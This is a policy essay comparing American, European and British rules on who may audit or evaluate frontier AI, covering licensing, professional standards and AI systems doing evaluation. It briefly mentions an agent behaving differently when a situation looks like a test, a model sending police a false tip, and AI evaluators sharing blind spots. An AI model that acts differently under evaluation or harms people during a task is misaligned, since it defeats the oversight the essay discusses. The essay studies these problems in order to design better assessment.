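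### Washington's competing models

Federal proposals differ on what to call the work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for arrangements in which outsiders "assess, evaluate, audit, or verify" AI. "Audit" tends to favour accountants and "evaluate" tends to favour machine-learning researchers and alignment specialists, while supporters of IVOs usually say "verify".

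The White House accord of 29 September 2026 asks for outside auditors or evaluators but does not define who qualifies, as Schellman's chief executive has complained. An accounting firm that examines a company's controls and a research group that tries to make the company's models misbehave could both claim to qualify, though the public would learn quite different things from their reports.

A draft of the Great American AI Act in Congress would license IVOs. This is the American approach closest to closure, because whoever issues the licences decides what training counts. California's registry, by contrast, is open to almost anyone.

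Three later proposals give the government itself a larger role. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

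Government evaluators do not need a professional licence, because the agency that employs them decides whether they are competent. Such an agency would probably recruit from the same groups as the British and American AI institutes, mainly machine-learning researchers, alignment specialists and security professionals. These groups could therefore get much of the work without becoming licensed professions.

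Anthropic proposed a less formal review in a June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. Developers would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would get access to their most capable models and an unredacted copy of their latest risk report. The evaluator would publish a review of the report's "analytical rigor" and say whether they disagreed with any of its key claims. This is much closer to academic peer review than to the Illinois audit, where the auditor mainly determines whether the company "substantially complied".

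A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October 2026. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This would help small research groups that cannot afford a long approval process, some of which know more about frontier models than any accounting firm, but it would also remove one safeguard against incompetent or overly friendly evaluators. The bill as leaked would also have overridden some state laws, so it could have affected what California and Illinois require of auditors. Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

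By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals.

### Europe's three kinds of assessor

The European Union recognises different experts for different kinds of AI. Its AI Act (2024) treats many systems as products and uses a method Europe already applies to lifts, toys and medical devices. Before selling a "high-risk" system, the provider must show that it meets legal requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. In some cases an outside organisation called a notified body must check this.

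Notified bodies are testing and certification organisations that a national authority has approved for a particular kind of product. The AI Act requires them to be independent of the companies they assess, to carry liability insurance, and to have enough staff at all times who know about the relevant AI systems, data and the Act's requirements. The national authority checks this before approving them, and can suspend or withdraw the approval later. No American law yet in force requires such a thorough check of an AI assessor's competence in advance.

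Technical standards determine how often companies need a notified body. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows an officially recognised standard, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The provider of a face-recognition system may then choose to assess the system itself. If it does not fully apply the standards, or they do not exist yet, it needs a notified body. The committees that write the standards therefore have considerable power over who gets the work, and people from industry, including engineers, have long worked on such committees. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late.

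For most other high-risk uses, providers assess themselves. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the Act's obligations for high-risk systems as mostly self-regulatory. New York City requires an outside auditor for hiring software but has no test of the auditor's competence. The EU has a demanding competence test for notified bodies, but companies that make hiring software are not required to use these bodies.

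The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to have an independent audit every year. The auditor must have proven expertise in risk management as well as technical competence. It gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. The Commission's detailed rules require a "reasonable level of assurance", which is the accountants' term. Platforms gave much of the first round of audits to large accounting firms.

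The EU turns to evaluators for the most capable general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models that could pose "systemic risks", such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. Signatories must test these models themselves and bring in "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators.

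The code is unusually specific about what evaluators should know. External evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are testing for, skill and experience in evaluating models, and the ability to keep information secure. For evaluation teams in general, the code lists these signs of expertise: a relevant doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience; the design of a published or widely used evaluation method; and three years' work in a relevant field. These are a researcher's credentials, which an alignment specialist with a good publication record could easily meet but a CPA without AI experience could not.

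The code lets a developer do without external evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. A public call lasting 20 working days is one way to show that it searched. The second exception is realistic, given how few people can do this work, but a developer could abuse it by offering poor terms or too little time. The developer also chooses the evaluator, although the EU's AI Office supervises compliance and the Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model.

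### Britain's plan to certify people

Britain has no general law that requires AI audits, but the government hopes that a good market in "assurance" will develop anyway. By assurance it means any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, which is a much looser definition than accountants use. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raises the concern that buyers cannot tell good providers from bad ones, and considers three ways to help them.

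One option is to certify or register the people who do the work, as many professions do. Another is to certify the process, so that a buyer knows a particular kind of test follows an agreed method. The government could also have an outside body examine whether firms are competent to provide a service and accredit those that are. Britain already checks many testing laboratories this way.

The department chose to start with the people who provide assurance. It reasoned that certifying processes and accrediting firms both depend on agreed technical standards, which AI assurance does not yet have. It planned to bring interested organisations together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that assurance providers need. These would form the basis for a later certification scheme. The department also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

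This order makes sense if standards will take years, because a professional body can require honesty and basic statistical knowledge straight away. But if evaluators can't agree on how to test a frontier model, an exam can test only whether candidates know the current methods and their weaknesses. Certifying individuals also does little about a firm that depends on one client, so Britain would have to deal with that problem separately.

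In Abbott's terms, Britain is trying to create a new profession, while Illinois has mostly adopted an existing profession's language. A British scheme could accept accountants, engineers and alignment specialists if they pass the same test, but developers can ignore it as long as it is voluntary.

The table below compares these arrangements with California's.

| Regime | Who may assess | Competence required | Who checks or chooses the assessor | Main vocabulary |
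|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Anyone independent of the employer and vendor | None specified | Employer chooses | Employment discrimination law |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent third party | "Demonstrated competence", including expertise in frontier model safety | Developer chooses | Accounting |
| California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | Registered auditors for compliance; designated IVOs for AI risks | Audit teams need the necessary skills; IVOs need "sufficient technical expertise" | GovOps registers auditors and designates IVOs; the Board of Accountancy investigates accountants | Accounting for audits, evaluation for IVOs |
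| White House accord | Outside auditors or evaluators | Not defined | Not defined | Auditing and evaluation |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Licensed IVOs | Set by the licence | Licensing authority | Verification |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Set by the government as employer | Government | Evaluation |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators | No licence | No licensing body | Evaluation |
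| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, or a notified body in some cases | Notified bodies need staff who know AI, data and the legal requirements | National authorities approve notified bodies | Product safety engineering |
| EU Digital Services Act | Independent auditors | Expertise in risk management and technical competence | Platform chooses; regulators supervise the platform | Accounting |
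| EU Code of Practice, most capable models | The developer and external evaluators | Expertise in the specific risk and in evaluating models | Developer chooses; AI Office supervises the developer | AI evaluation research |
| UK roadmap (voluntary) | Any assurance provider | A skills framework, still to be agreed | A future scheme for certifying people | Assurance, in a broad sense |

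## Should any one profession control the work?

California, Illinois and the European Union all let people from several professions assess AI, which could be a mistake. Doctors, lawyers and accountants won exclusive rights over some kinds of work partly because the public cannot easily tell good practitioners from bad ones. The public has the same difficulty judging the people who build and test frontier models.

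### Licensing the people who build AI

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that only licensed engineers should be allowed to engineer commercial AI products. To get a licence, they would have to complete standardised training and prove their competence. They would then follow technical and ethical standards that the profession wrote for each field of use, such as medicine. Colleagues and members of the public could complain to a professional tribunal, which could end a careless engineer's career, and people harmed by a product could sue for malpractice. NSPE, the licensed engineers' society, wants something similar for AI that affects public safety, but Sharma would create a new profession instead of extending an existing one.

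The argument's premise is that bad engineering decisions cause much of the harm. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients and predict how ill they would become. One review that Sharma cites examined 62 diagnostic and prognostic models and found none fit for clinical use. Many of the errors were basic, so better training for engineers would probably have prevented some of them. It is less clear that better-trained engineers would stop a frontier model from deceiving people, because even the best researchers don't know how to rule that out.

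Sharma also argues that nobody else will fix the problem, because companies reward speed, governments lack the expertise to regulate design decisions in detail, and plaintiffs have had little success in court. The point about governments is weaker for frontier models, since Britain's AISI employs researchers who test them before release. But AISI cannot order a company to change a model, whereas the company's own engineers could refuse to build it. Sharma's case therefore depends heavily on whether engineers could realistically refuse if they had a licence.

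### Could licensed employees resist their employers?

Sharma compares AI companies with hospitals. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean malpractice. Likewise, if the profession banned open release of highly capable models, Meta could not order its engineers to release one openly. An engineer who left over such a dispute would keep their licence and could use it to attract investors or clients.

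A doctor's refusal to operate has force because the hospital can't give the operation to someone without a licence. American manufacturers can often avoid this limit for engineering work, because most states have an "industrial exemption" that lets their employees do it unlicensed. An AI company with a similar exemption could replace anyone who refused with someone unlicensed, and a company without one could move the work abroad.

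Even employees with formal authority can find it hard to use. The Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees check aircraft designs on its behalf. A congressional investigation into the 737 MAX crashes disclosed that 39% of these employees who answered a 2016 company survey reported signs of undue pressure.

Another difficulty is the standard by which courts would judge engineers. Sharma favours customary care, under which a court asks whether other experts in the field would accept what the defendant did. This protects careful engineers from juries that don't understand the technology. But a handful of companies employ most of the people who have trained a frontier model, so the custom would largely be those companies' practice. The standard would give little help to an engineer who refused to follow a common but dangerous practice.

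Sharma's proposal is more persuasive about who should approve a product. In 1981, walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 114 people. The main engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee disagreed, holding that the engineer who seals a design is responsible for all its structural elements. Sharma would apply the same rule to AI, so the person who approved a product would be responsible for everything from training data to red teaming.

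A government could adopt that rule by licensing only the people who approve frontier models for release, not every AI engineer. It would forbid companies to release a frontier model without a licensed person's signature. The executives who now make that decision need no professional qualification. A chief executive could still look for a licensed person willing to sign on request, but that person would be risking their career.

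Bryan Choi, another law professor, doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard, because the field is young and its members don't agree on methods. Sharma replies that these are the very reasons to create a profession, because it would make engineers pool what they know. This is a good argument for founding a professional body, but a weaker one for letting it exclude people straight away. Evaluators studying for an exam written in 2024, for example, might have learned to rely on a model's written reasoning, which has since become less informative.

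### Waiting until the knowledge settles

Cybersecurity has already faced this choice. In *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013), the US National Research Council examined whether to professionalise the field and found it too broad and diverse to treat as a single occupation. It recommended professionalising a particular cybersecurity occupation only if the work was well defined and stable, professionalisation could help to remedy deficiencies in the workforce, and the benefits outweighed the costs.

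The council warned that a compulsory credential could keep out talented people while employers were short of staff, and could give employers false certainty about who was best for a job. It also warned of obsolescence, where the knowledge behind the credential is out of date by the time experts agree on a standard, and ossification, where a standard discourages workers from developing their skills further.

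AI jobs differ on this test. Bias audits of hiring software in New York City pass fairly easily, because the arithmetic is stable and an audit based on random scores is obviously deficient. Judging whether a frontier model would resist human control fails on stability. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks outside groups could usefully audit companies, but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has got ahead of the science. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. A good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that the model learned in training to do well on that benchmark. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, likewise calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

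Waiting has drawbacks too, because the work goes ahead anyway. Large developers in Illinois must hire an auditor from 2028, whatever evaluators have agreed by then. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), written with CDT, describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. If governments set no conditions, the companies being examined will decide who is competent.

Governments can avoid some of this by starting with rules that will not soon go out of date, such as bans on financial ties and duties to publish methods. These would help even if today's tests turned out to be useless. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, asks policymakers to prioritise a skills framework for people who provide assurance. A government can revise such a framework without changing anyone's legal right to work.

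Cybersecurity took roughly this route. In 2017 NIST published a common list of the tasks, knowledge and skills that security jobs involve. The US Defense Department had long required certificates for many security jobs, but its 2023 rules let staff qualify through a degree, training or a certificate, and also require them to show they can do the job. In 2021 Britain set up a professional council that awards titles by specialism, including chartered status. Singapore restricted entry the most. Since 2022 it has required a licence to sell penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) or security monitoring, but it left most other security work open.

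It is hard to tell whether these schemes made systems safer, because attackers and technology changed over the same years. They do show that a government can regulate one risky service without waiting for the whole field to become a profession. But frontier models are changing quickly, so AI regulators probably won't have a decade to experiment.

### Sharing control

Mirko Noordegraaf, a Dutch scholar of public management, gives a reason not to seek one profession to control AI safety work. *Protective or connective professionalism?* (2020) argues that professions traditionally protected their expertise by keeping outsiders away, and that this no longer works well because many cases cut across specialisms and clients are readier to question experts. Professionals therefore have to earn their authority by working with other experts, clients and the public.

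AI safety fits this description well. No single group could have fully explained the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, or prevented every similar failure. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks frontier companies to embed several evaluation organisations with expertise in different risks. It also asks companies to let evaluators disclose disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. If a security tester thought a sandbox was sound and an alignment specialist did not, for example, a single overall opinion would hide the dispute.

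*Connective professionalism* (Adams, Clegg, Eyal and colleagues, 2020) criticises Noordegraaf's account for treating two simplified models as if they described a historical change. Professionals have always worked with other people, and many professions still defend exclusive rights. *How professional actions connect and protect* (Faulconbridge, Henriksen and Seabrooke, 2021) adds that professionals can work with others and defend their rights at the same time. In the AICPA's partnership with the insurer AIUC, for example, accountants gained access to technical tests, but the SOC 2 examination remains work for CPAs.

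Exclusive rights can also make teamwork easier. A surgeon doesn't have to test an anaesthetist's knowledge before each operation, because the anaesthetist is licensed. The lead auditor in one of the consortia that Brundage and colleagues propose would have to judge an evaluator's competence from publications and reputation. When work is shared, it is easier for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked it, as happened before the Kansas City collapse. A mixed team therefore needs a named person who answers for the whole result, even if no profession controls the work.

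### Comparing three audits

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could overlook the main ways AI becomes dangerous, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. CDT's *Assessing AI* (2025) says assessors should be impartial and free to choose what they examine and how they describe it. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, thinks outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

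These concerns suggest five questions to ask about any audit. Suppose a frontier developer chooses and pays an outside auditor to give an opinion on whether its coding agent is safe to use inside the company. An accounting firm could lead the audit and hire AI specialists. An evaluation group could lead it under AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. Or a mixed team could do it under a named lead, with each specialist free to publish a dissent. The scores in the table are rough judgements, where 2 means yes, 1 means partly and 0 means mostly no.

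| Question | Accountant-led | Evaluator-led | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the audit reach the main sources of danger? | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Does it cover the harms that affect people most? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Can the auditor choose the scope and report freely? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is the auditor independent of the developer? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Can the findings change what the developer does? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

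Accountants would check whether staff approve the agent's access and review its alerts. Their specialists might also discover that the agent behaves differently when a situation looks like a test, but only if the lead auditor knows enough to ask, whereas evaluators would look for this from the start.

Neither group would naturally study discrimination or the agent's effect on employees. Broadband Breakfast reports CDT's concern that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss civil rights harms. A mixed team could include people who study such harms, but the developer might leave them out, so the mixed team scores only 1.

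Scope is a weakness for accountants because clients can negotiate the criteria. Liability could also narrow their work. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US government's telecommunications and information agency (NTIA), cites a commenter who thought AI audits should stay close to yes-or-no questions if auditors could be liable for false assurance. Such audits would produce clearer opinions but leave out many of the hardest judgements. Evaluators may have more freedom over what they write, but they can't examine a system that the developer doesn't show them.

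Evaluators get zero for independence, the harshest score in the table. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. A developer could also influence an evaluator by hinting at future access. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, notes that many assessment organisations are small enough to depend financially on the companies they assess. A large accounting firm can more easily afford to lose a client, though the developer still pays it. A mixed team gets 1 because it would have the accountants' independence rules but also the evaluators' ties to developers.

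None of the three could order the developer to fix anything, though an accountant's adverse opinion might alarm the board and an evaluator's published findings might embarrass the company.

The mixed audit scores higher partly because of how the test is designed, since the team combines the other groups' strengths and the test leaves out cost, delay and quarrels. Changing the conditions of the audit could help as much as mixing the team. Suppose a public body chose and paid the auditor, and the developer could not use the agent until it had fixed any serious problem. Accountants and evaluators would each gain one point for independence and one for power to change the developer's behaviour. Either group would then score 6, the same as the mixed team under the original conditions.

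### When AI systems do the evaluating

All these arguments are based on the assumption that people do most of the work, but AI systems already do part of it. Frontier companies use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and AI models increasingly read evaluation records. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one model tests another through simulated conversations and a third scores the results. Anthropic had earlier asked an AI agent to find a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers combined many investigations. Newer models would probably do better.

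An automated test can do harm while it runs, as happened with AISI's cyber test and the false tip to the police, so reading the results afterwards is not enough.

A second AI evaluator adds little if it misses the same dangerous runs as the first. Suppose each misses 10% of dangerous runs, and a shared weakness accounts for 8 of those 10 percentage points. Together they will still miss just over 8% of the runs, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

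Automated evaluation would affect each group's claim differently.

| Group | Work that AI could take over | Claim that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | Running benchmarks and training experiments | Judging whether a result means what it seems to mean |
| Alignment specialists | Writing test scenarios and reading transcripts | Finding out whether AI evaluators are trustworthy |
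| Safety engineers | Listing hazards and drafting safety cases | Judging whether protections could all fail together |
| Security professionals | Routine attacks on models and software | Limiting what AI evaluators can reach |
| AI ethicists | Comparing error rates between groups | Working with the people a system affects |
| Auditors | Matching logs to approvals | Signing an independent opinion |
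| Lawyers | Drafting incident reports | Giving advice for which a court or bar can hold them responsible |

Abbott wrote about a similar process, commodification, in which a profession's knowledge becomes part of a product that others can buy. Commodification threatens evaluators most where their work is routine, but those who can show that the automated tests are wrong would become more valuable.

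The last column of the table will shrink if AI systems become better than people at these judgements as well, but someone would still have to answer for the result. A court can order an accountant to pay damages, and a state can take away a lawyer's licence. A developer can retrain or withdraw an AI evaluator, but that doesn't compensate a victim, and the evaluator has no career to protect. Accountants, lawyers and licensed engineers are therefore better placed to answer for the work, even when they would be worse at doing it.

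That advantage is useful to the public only if the person who signs can check the work. Auditors' sampling methods would help, but only if that person can recognise a mistake. For example, if they reread 300 randomly chosen records that an AI evaluator had passed and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that the evaluator was wrong about fewer than 1% of all the records it passed.

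Reviewers may also defer to an AI model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh changed some of their scores after reading a model's reasons. They may have been right to do so, but a reviewer who has read the model's explanation no longer provides a fully independent check. Recording the reviewer's judgement before they see the explanation would be safer.

Auditor independence would also need new rules. An auditor with no shares in a developer might still use that developer's model to examine the developer's systems. The developer could then influence the audit through an ordinary software update, without offering anyone money or a job. An auditor could reduce this risk by using models from several companies and testing each model on cases with known answers.

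The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A licensed signatory could easily end up in that position if AI agents ran thousands of tests overnight and the company wanted a signature by morning. A law that requires a signature should therefore let the signatory see the original records and delay the release until they have checked a sample.
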